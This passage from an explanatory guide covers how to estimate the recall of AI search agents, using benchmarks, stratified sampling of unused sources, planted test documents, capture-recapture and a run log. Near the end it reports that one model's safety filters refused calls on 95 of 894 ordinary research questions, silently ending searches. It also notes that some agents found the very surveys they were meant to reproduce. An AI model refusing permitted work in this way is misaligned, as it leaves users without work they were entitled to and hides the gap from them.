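Suppose an employer uses a model to select 100 of 1,000 applicants, hires them, and finds after a year that 80 are doing well. Any number of the 900 rejected applicants might also have done well, so the model's recall could be anywhere between 8% and 100%. Having a manager reread the rejected applications would show only whether the manager agrees with the model, and both may undervalue the same people. The correction for verification bias can't help either, because it requires performance data on at least some rejected applicants.

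The employer could get that information by hiring a few rejected applicants at random. If it hired 20 and 10 did well, it would estimate that 450 of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well, with a 95% interval from about 245 to 655. The model's recall would then be about 15%. Even a perfect model would have low recall, because with only 100 jobs to fill it could select at most 100 of the 530 suitable applicants. It is more useful to compare the 80% of selected applicants who did well with the 50% of randomly chosen rejects who did, because this shows that the model was better than chance.

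Few employers would run this experiment because they would expect the extra hires to do worse, and in a job such as flying a plane it would be dangerous. They might instead look at people whom the model had rejected and a manager hired anyway, but the manager presumably saw something promising in them. How rejected applicants later perform at other companies is also weak evidence, because those companies offer different jobs and use their own hiring filters.

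## Search agents that choose what to read

The filters described so far score or label every item in a collection. A search agent is a language model that instead looks for its own material. Given a question, it writes search queries, reads some of the results, searches again, and then writes a report with citations. It may open 50 documents out of millions, and on the open web nobody can list the ones it passed over.

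### From question to report

The software around the model, called the harness, runs each search and adds the results to the text the model is working from. The model then writes another query, opens a document or starts its report. The model usually decides when it has enough information, although the harness may limit the time or the number of searches.

The search tool discards a lot of text before the model sees any. *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that divides documents into overlapping passages of up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. For each query, it picks the 300 passages that match best, ranks them again with a more detailed model and keeps ten, normally from ten different documents. The agent sees only the best snippet from each, about a tenth of the passage. It can ask for more of a document it has already come across, but it won't see a relevant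 document ranked eleventh unless a later query returns it. The tool is this selective because every result stays in the model's working text until the end of the run, and irrelevant passages make the useful ones harder to find.

### Where a source can drop out

A relevant source can fail to reach the report at four points.

| Point of loss | Example | What a complete log contains |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the index | A report that the search engine has never copied | Nothing about the source |
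| In the index, but returned by no query | A paper that uses other words for the same idea | The queries, but not the source |
| Returned, but not opened | A paper with an unpromising title | The source's name and its place in the results |
| Opened, but left out of the report | A study the model judged unimportant | The source and the text the model received |

With a log, a person can list every source the agent found and didn't use, but still has to read them to learn whether any were relevant. If the agent never found a source, a person can't tell from the log whether it was missing from the index or no query returned it. They can usually find out by searching the index for the source's exact title, if somebody already knows the source exists.

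*Question's Gambit* (Hamidi Rad, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2026) calculates recall separately for the documents that searches returned, those whose title or snippet the agent saw, and those it opened or cited. A large drop from one figure to the next shows where the agent is losing relevant documents. As with any filters in series, the final recall is the product of the shares kept at each stage.

### Tests against experts' lists

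*TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) collected 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, with 3,815 cited papers. It gave each survey's topic to seven commercial research agents and counted how many of the survey's cited papers each agent listed. OpenAI's o3 did best, with a recall of 20.92%. The other six had recalls between 3% and 15%.

Part of the gap comes from list length. The experts' lists averaged 53 papers and o3's about 35, so o3 could not have exceeded 67% even if every paper it listed had been right. Three newer agents listed more papers.

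| Agent | Papers listed per survey | Experts' papers among them | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 | 11.1 | 20.92% | 29% |
| Kimi-K3 | 66 | 11.1 | 20.89% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 94 | 12.6 | 23.75% | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 171 | 13.3 | 25.14% | 8% |

Qwen3.8-Max listed about 136 more papers per survey than o3 but found only about two more of the experts' choices. The comparison is inexact because the newer agents received a description of the topic instead of the survey's title. The o3 figure is also somewhat high, since its recall averaged 17.8% over three runs.

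The scores of the weaker agents partly reflect their instructions. Zhang and colleagues told three of them to list only papers on the preprint server arXiv, and Gemini's prompt mistakenly described the field as "LLM alignment" for every survey. The finding that all the agents had low recall is therefore more convincing than their ranking.

TaxoBench scores only the final lists, so it can't show where in the search the missing papers were lost. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026) tracks target papers through the search. Kim, Lee and colleagues asked 184 researchers which earlier papers had helped, or could have helped, 207 of their computer-science projects. This gave 894 research questions, with 4,845 target papers in a collection of about 191,000. The agents had to find the targets from the question alone.

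One agent used GPT-4.1 and a search tool that ranks papers by similarity of meaning. Out of every 100 target papers:

- 70 were among the first 100 results when the researchers put the original question straight into the search tool
- 46 came up in at least one of the agent's searches
- 41 reached the top 20 of its final ranking.

The agent's searches never returned 54 of the 100 targets, and only about five more were lost afterwards. Kim and colleagues likewise conclude that the main problem is that searches return too few of the useful papers. They report that the agent kept only 57% of the targets in the search tool's first 100 results, but at least a third of those targets never appeared in the agent's own searches, so it could not have kept them.

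A second agent, which used o3 and ran longer searches, did lose many papers after finding them. Its searches found about half the targets, but only 36% reached its top 20. In one run, its first search returned two of the four targets, in first and fifth place, but after 22 tool calls the agent left both out of its ranking. A log makes this kind of mistake easy to spot.

In another run, the GPT-4.1 agent's searches returned none of the four targets, although three were among the search tool's first 30 results for the original question. The agent saw fewer than 30 results and then drifted into general searches about transfer learning. A reader of the log could see this drift, but not the papers the searches missed.

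Newer models found more. Kim and colleagues tested five models on 23 questions from projects published between May and August 2026.

| Model | Targets that a search returned | Targets in the final top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 42% | 39% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58% | 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 47% |

With only 23 questions, small differences mean little. But the two strongest models found clearly more targets and also left more of them out of their top 20. Claude Fable 5.1's searches missed 37% of the targets, and another 16% came up without reaching the top 20. As models get better at searching, it becomes more worthwhile to check what they found and didn't use. (Claude Fable 5.1 may have seen some of these projects in training.)

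Letting the GPT-4.1 agent read beyond the abstracts changed its recall by at most four points, so a person checking such an agent should look at its queries first.

Recall also depends on the kind of question. *ScholarQuest* (Pan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested search systems on 1,111 computer-science questions, and the best complete system reached a recall of 35%. On 100 questions that specialists had checked and refined, GPT-5.6-Sol reached 65%. It found 82% of the papers when the question named a task, dataset or experimental setting, but only 41% when it set limits on what to include. One question of the second kind asked for papers on remote replication but not local replication. Three agents also searched for local replication, and none found any of the eight correct papers.

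### Results on a fixed collection

Two agents that search the web on different days may get different results, and nobody knows every relevant page. BrowseComp-Plus avoids these problems by using 830 questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. People have verified which documents provide the evidence for each answer, an average of 6.1 per question. *Self-Evolving Search Index* (2026) explains that the benchmark's official rules define evidence recall as the share of these documents that the agent's searches return over the whole run. A document counts even if the agent never uses it.

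Many of the headline results on this test are for accuracy, which is a poor guide to recall. On average, 2.9 of the evidence documents contain the answer, so an agent that finds only one of them may answer correctly with evidence recall of about 16%. That is enough for somebody who wants a single fact, but too low for a search meant to find all the evidence.

Changing how an agent searches can make a large difference to its results, even with the same model. Hamidi Rad and colleagues replaced the agent's first search with a separate search for each clue in the question, then merged and reranked the results. GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 83.1% to 90.5%, and recall improved for the documents returned, previewed and opened. Vuong and colleagues also changed the harness but not the models, and their harness had the highest evidence recall with each of three models on each of three tests, one of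 which had 553 million documents. A recall figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, harness and search tool.

Agents are also poor judges of when to stop searching. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (Soudani, Lingg and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on BrowseComp-Plus and two other collections, one of them legal. Recall rose quickly in the first few searches and then levelled off, while the agents increasingly retrieved documents they had already seen. In one case, the answer was available after eight rounds, but the agent continued for 23.

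Anyone with an agent's log can calculate what share of the documents returned by each search are new. If the share falls towards zero, the agent may have found nearly everything, or its queries may all be similar. A falling share is therefore weak evidence, like a run of irrelevant documents in active learning. Soudani and colleagues suggest also measuring how much each query differs from the last one and how many parts of the question the agent has covered. They used these measures to tell agents when to continue, change direction or stop. On BrowseComp-Plus, this reduced the number of searches by an average of 14 per question and raised accuracy by about three points.

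Results on a fixed collection may not carry over to the web. Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* that such a collection leaves out the behaviour of open-web search. A fixed collection also removes one of the four points of loss, because its index contains all the evidence documents.

### What an expert's list leaves out

An expert's citations are only one reasonable selection, and TaxoBench has just one list per survey. The researchers in ScholarCatalyst also reviewed papers that search tools suggested but they had not cited, and judged 35% of them useful to the project. Of the target papers for the narrower questions, 44% were not in the project's own references. In a small check on one project, co-authors picked only 43–60% of the papers the first author had picked.

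These researchers were deciding which papers could have helped a project, not which ones belong in a survey, so the 44% does not apply directly to TaxoBench, but it is a good reason not to treat every uncited paper as a mistake. Suppose an expert cites 53 papers and another 27 would have been equally suitable. An agent lists 35 papers, including 11 that the expert cited and 10 of the other 27. Measured against the citations, its precision is 31% and its recall is 21%. Measured against all 80 suitable papers, its precision is 60% and its recall is 26%. Using only the expert's citations therefore understates the agent's precision much more than its recall.

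An agent can also find the survey whose references it is supposed to reproduce. Zhang and colleagues counted 119 cases in which an agent listed that survey. Listing it did not directly raise the agent's recall, because a survey does not cite itself, but the agent could have copied its references. For their later test, the researchers replaced the survey titles with descriptions and told the agents not to copy existing surveys.

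Counting sources may be the wrong measure if many of them make the same point. Zhao and colleagues had specialists divide each of 739 questions into the parts that a good answer needs, give each part a weight and find documents for it. They also removed documents only weakly related to the question from an older answer list. Their measure counts each part once, however many documents cover it. If three parts have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, an agent that finds ten documents on the first and none on the others scores 50%.

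### Sampling what the agent did not cite

If the agent searched a fixed collection, the discard set is everything in it that the agent did not cite. For example, if an agent searches a company's 100,000 documents and cites 50, the discard set is the other 99,950. The log divides this set into three groups, which people can sample separately, as in any stratified sample.

| Group | Documents | Number read by a person | Relevant among those read | Estimated relevant |
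|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 50 | 50 | 45 | 45 |
| Opened but not cited | 150 | 150 | 15 | 15 |
| Returned but not opened | 1,800 | 300 | 6 | 36 |
| Never returned | 98,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 45 out of 96, or 47%. But by the rule of three, the last group could still contain 196 relevant documents, which would put recall at 15%. After reading 2,000 documents, which takes 100 hours at the TREC pace, the person still can't tell whether the agent found about half of the relevant documents or about a seventh.

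The check is still useful because it shows that the agent's searches returned at least as many relevant documents as it cited. Reading the 150 opened documents takes less than eight hours and finds 15 relevant ones. To find relevant documents that no search returned, a person could start with the search tool's first few hundred results for the original question. In ScholarCatalyst, the first 100 results contained 70% of the targets, far more than the agents' searches did. Such results can add missing documents but can't replace the random sample, because the search tool selected them.

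Reported recall is much higher for agents that review documents for lawsuits. *Agentic AI Document Review Is Transformative for Complex Litigation* (Tai, Chivers and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several language models divide the work, check each other and decide which documents need a closer look. In the system's last ten completed reviews for relevance, estimated recall averaged 97.8%. The lowest estimate was 93.4%, and four were 100%.

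The figures come from Syllo, which sells the system, and from lawyers and an academic who advises the company. They cover ten of more than 80 reviews. An estimate of exactly 100% means only that the validation sample contained no missed documents, as with the active-learning tool in the Redgrave study.

These reviews also set the agents an easier search problem than TaxoBench did. The lawyers supplied the whole collection and the system had to mark every relevant document in it, whereas TaxoBench required agents to choose a few dozen papers from the web. The 98% recall in the legal reviews is therefore consistent with the 21% on TaxoBench. An independent test on a collection whose relevant documents are already known would show how much of the 98% comes from the system and how much from the way its users validated it.

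### Sampling on the open web

On the web, people can sample the results that the agent's searches returned but the agent did not use. There may be many of them. In ScholarQuest, GPT-5.6-Sol came across about 1,095 candidate papers per question.

Suppose a report cites 40 relevant sources and the log contains 1,000 other results. A person reads a random 200 of these and finds eight relevant, so the agent probably passed over about 40 relevant results. This means the agent used about half of the relevant sources that its searches returned, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 70%. Recall over the whole web can only be lower, because this calculation leaves out relevant sources that the searches did not return.

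A short report should omit sources that repeat each other, so the marker should also note whether each omitted source adds anything new. If all eight make points already in the report, the agent may have chosen well. If one contradicts the main conclusion, the report needs correcting even if recall is high.

A reviewer can get a second group of sources to sample by rerunning the agent's queries and asking for more results. If the agent saw only the first ten results of each search, the reviewer could look at results 11 to 50. Relevant sources there would suggest that the search tool's limit was too strict. Search results change, so it is best to do this soon after the agent's run.

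### Testing with known sources

Neither of these samples can show which sources the queries missed altogether. Checking for those requires relevant sources identified independently of the agent's search. A specialist can list some before the run, keep the list from the agent, and check how many of them the agent finds.

Suppose the specialist lists 30 sources and the report cites 18 of them. Recall on the list is 60%, with a 95% interval of 41% to 77%. The specialist then traces the 12 missing sources:

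- Two do not come up even in a search for their exact titles, so they are probably not in the index.
- Six are in the index but not in any of the agent's results.
- Three came up in a search, but the agent did not open them.
- One is a source that the agent opened and left out.

The best remedy here is to improve the queries. Telling the model to read more carefully would recover at most four of the 12.

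Specialists tend to list well-known sources, which are also the easiest to find, so the 60% is probably too high for relevant sources in general. A better list would include some sources from another database, a colleague in a neighbouring field or the references of an obscure paper. The agent also should not have access to the list. When Kim and colleagues gave an agent the finished paper's references, its recall on the main research questions rose from 39% to 74%.

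In a fixed collection, people can also plant test documents. A company worried that the agent misses spreadsheets could add 20 relevant ones, with different layouts and code names, to a copy of its files. If the agent finds only two, the company has found a serious gap that a random sample might not reveal if it contained no spreadsheets. But finding 18 of the 20 would not mean that recall is 90%, because the company decided how hard the test documents were to find. The company should delete the copy afterwards so that nobody mistakes a planted spreadsheet for evidence. Planting pages on the open web is a bad idea, since they could mislead other people and may never enter the search engine's index.

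### Comparing two runs

Running the search twice also lets us estimate what is missing. Suppose one run finds 60 relevant sources, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. These are the same numbers as in the earlier example of two lawyers, so the capture-recapture formula again gives a total of 100. The runs found 80 between them, so both missed about 20. Chance alone gives this estimate a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 36 missed sources.

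The formula also assumes that the two lists are independent. Two runs with the same search engine are not independent, because neither can find what the engine never returns. In ScholarCatalyst, 30% of the targets were outside the search tool's first 100 results. Two agents used the tool, and at least 90% of these targets were in neither agent's top 20.

If the search engine fails to return the same 30% of relevant sources in both runs, the estimate of 100 covers only the other 70%. The true total is about 143, both runs missed about 63, and their combined recall is 56% instead of 80%. Adding a third run with the same engine would not correct this.

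Using the same model for both runs also makes the estimate too low. The model is likely to write similar queries each time and prefer the same well-known sources, so the two lists overlap more than independent ones would. Different models search differently. For example, queries in ScholarQuest averaged three words for GPT-5.6-Sol and five for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A better comparison would use two models and two search engines, or pair an ordinary search with a person following references from paper to paper. The runs may still miss the same obscure sources, so it is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

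Irrelevant sources cause the opposite error, inflating the estimate. Suppose ten of the sources found only by the first run and ten found only by the second are irrelevant. Removing them shrinks the lists to 50 and 40, still with 30 in common, and lowers the estimated total from 100 to 67. Somebody should check the sources for relevance before doing the calculation.

Low overlap between two good runs is a clear sign that each missed a lot. High overlap is harder to interpret, because the runs may have found nearly everything or missed the same things.

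### A minimal record of one run

All of these checks depend on a record of the search. The harness should write it automatically, because a model's own account may be incomplete. Pan and colleagues use a harness that logs the actions in each round and how those actions change the pool of papers.

The record should include errors, refusals and partial reading. When Kim and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5.1 as a long-running research agent, its safety filters declined at least one call on 95 of the 894 questions. A refusal in the middle of a run ended the search, and someone who saw only the final list would not have known. In another of their experiments, the harness cut off each paper after 12,000 characters, about 41% of a typical paper's text.

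The example below is invented.

| Entry | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The exact question and instructions, and the date | Studies of drug X and stroke, 1 December 2026 |
| System | The model and harness versions, settings and limits | Up to 30 searches |
| Index | The search engine or collection, with any date limits, blocked sites or excluded file types | Two medical databases, no scanned files |
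| Searches | Every query in order, with the results and their ranks, including searches that returned nothing | 24 queries, 150 different sources |
| Reading | Which sources the agent opened, how much text it received and which failed to load | 45 opened, of which 3 failed |
| Report | Which sources the agent cited, and where | 28 cited, 14 read but not cited |
| Ending | Why the run stopped, and any errors or refusals | The model decided it had enough |
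| Checks | Who marked the sample, how many items they read and what they found | All 122 unused sources read, 9 relevant |
| Known sources | How many of the held-back sources the agent found, and where it lost the others | 6 of 10 found, 3 returned by no query, 1 not in the index |

In this example, reading all 122 sources that the agent found but did not cite would take about six hours at the TREC pace, so nobody needs to draw a sample. The person should save a copy of each page, because it may change or disappear before anyone else can check it.
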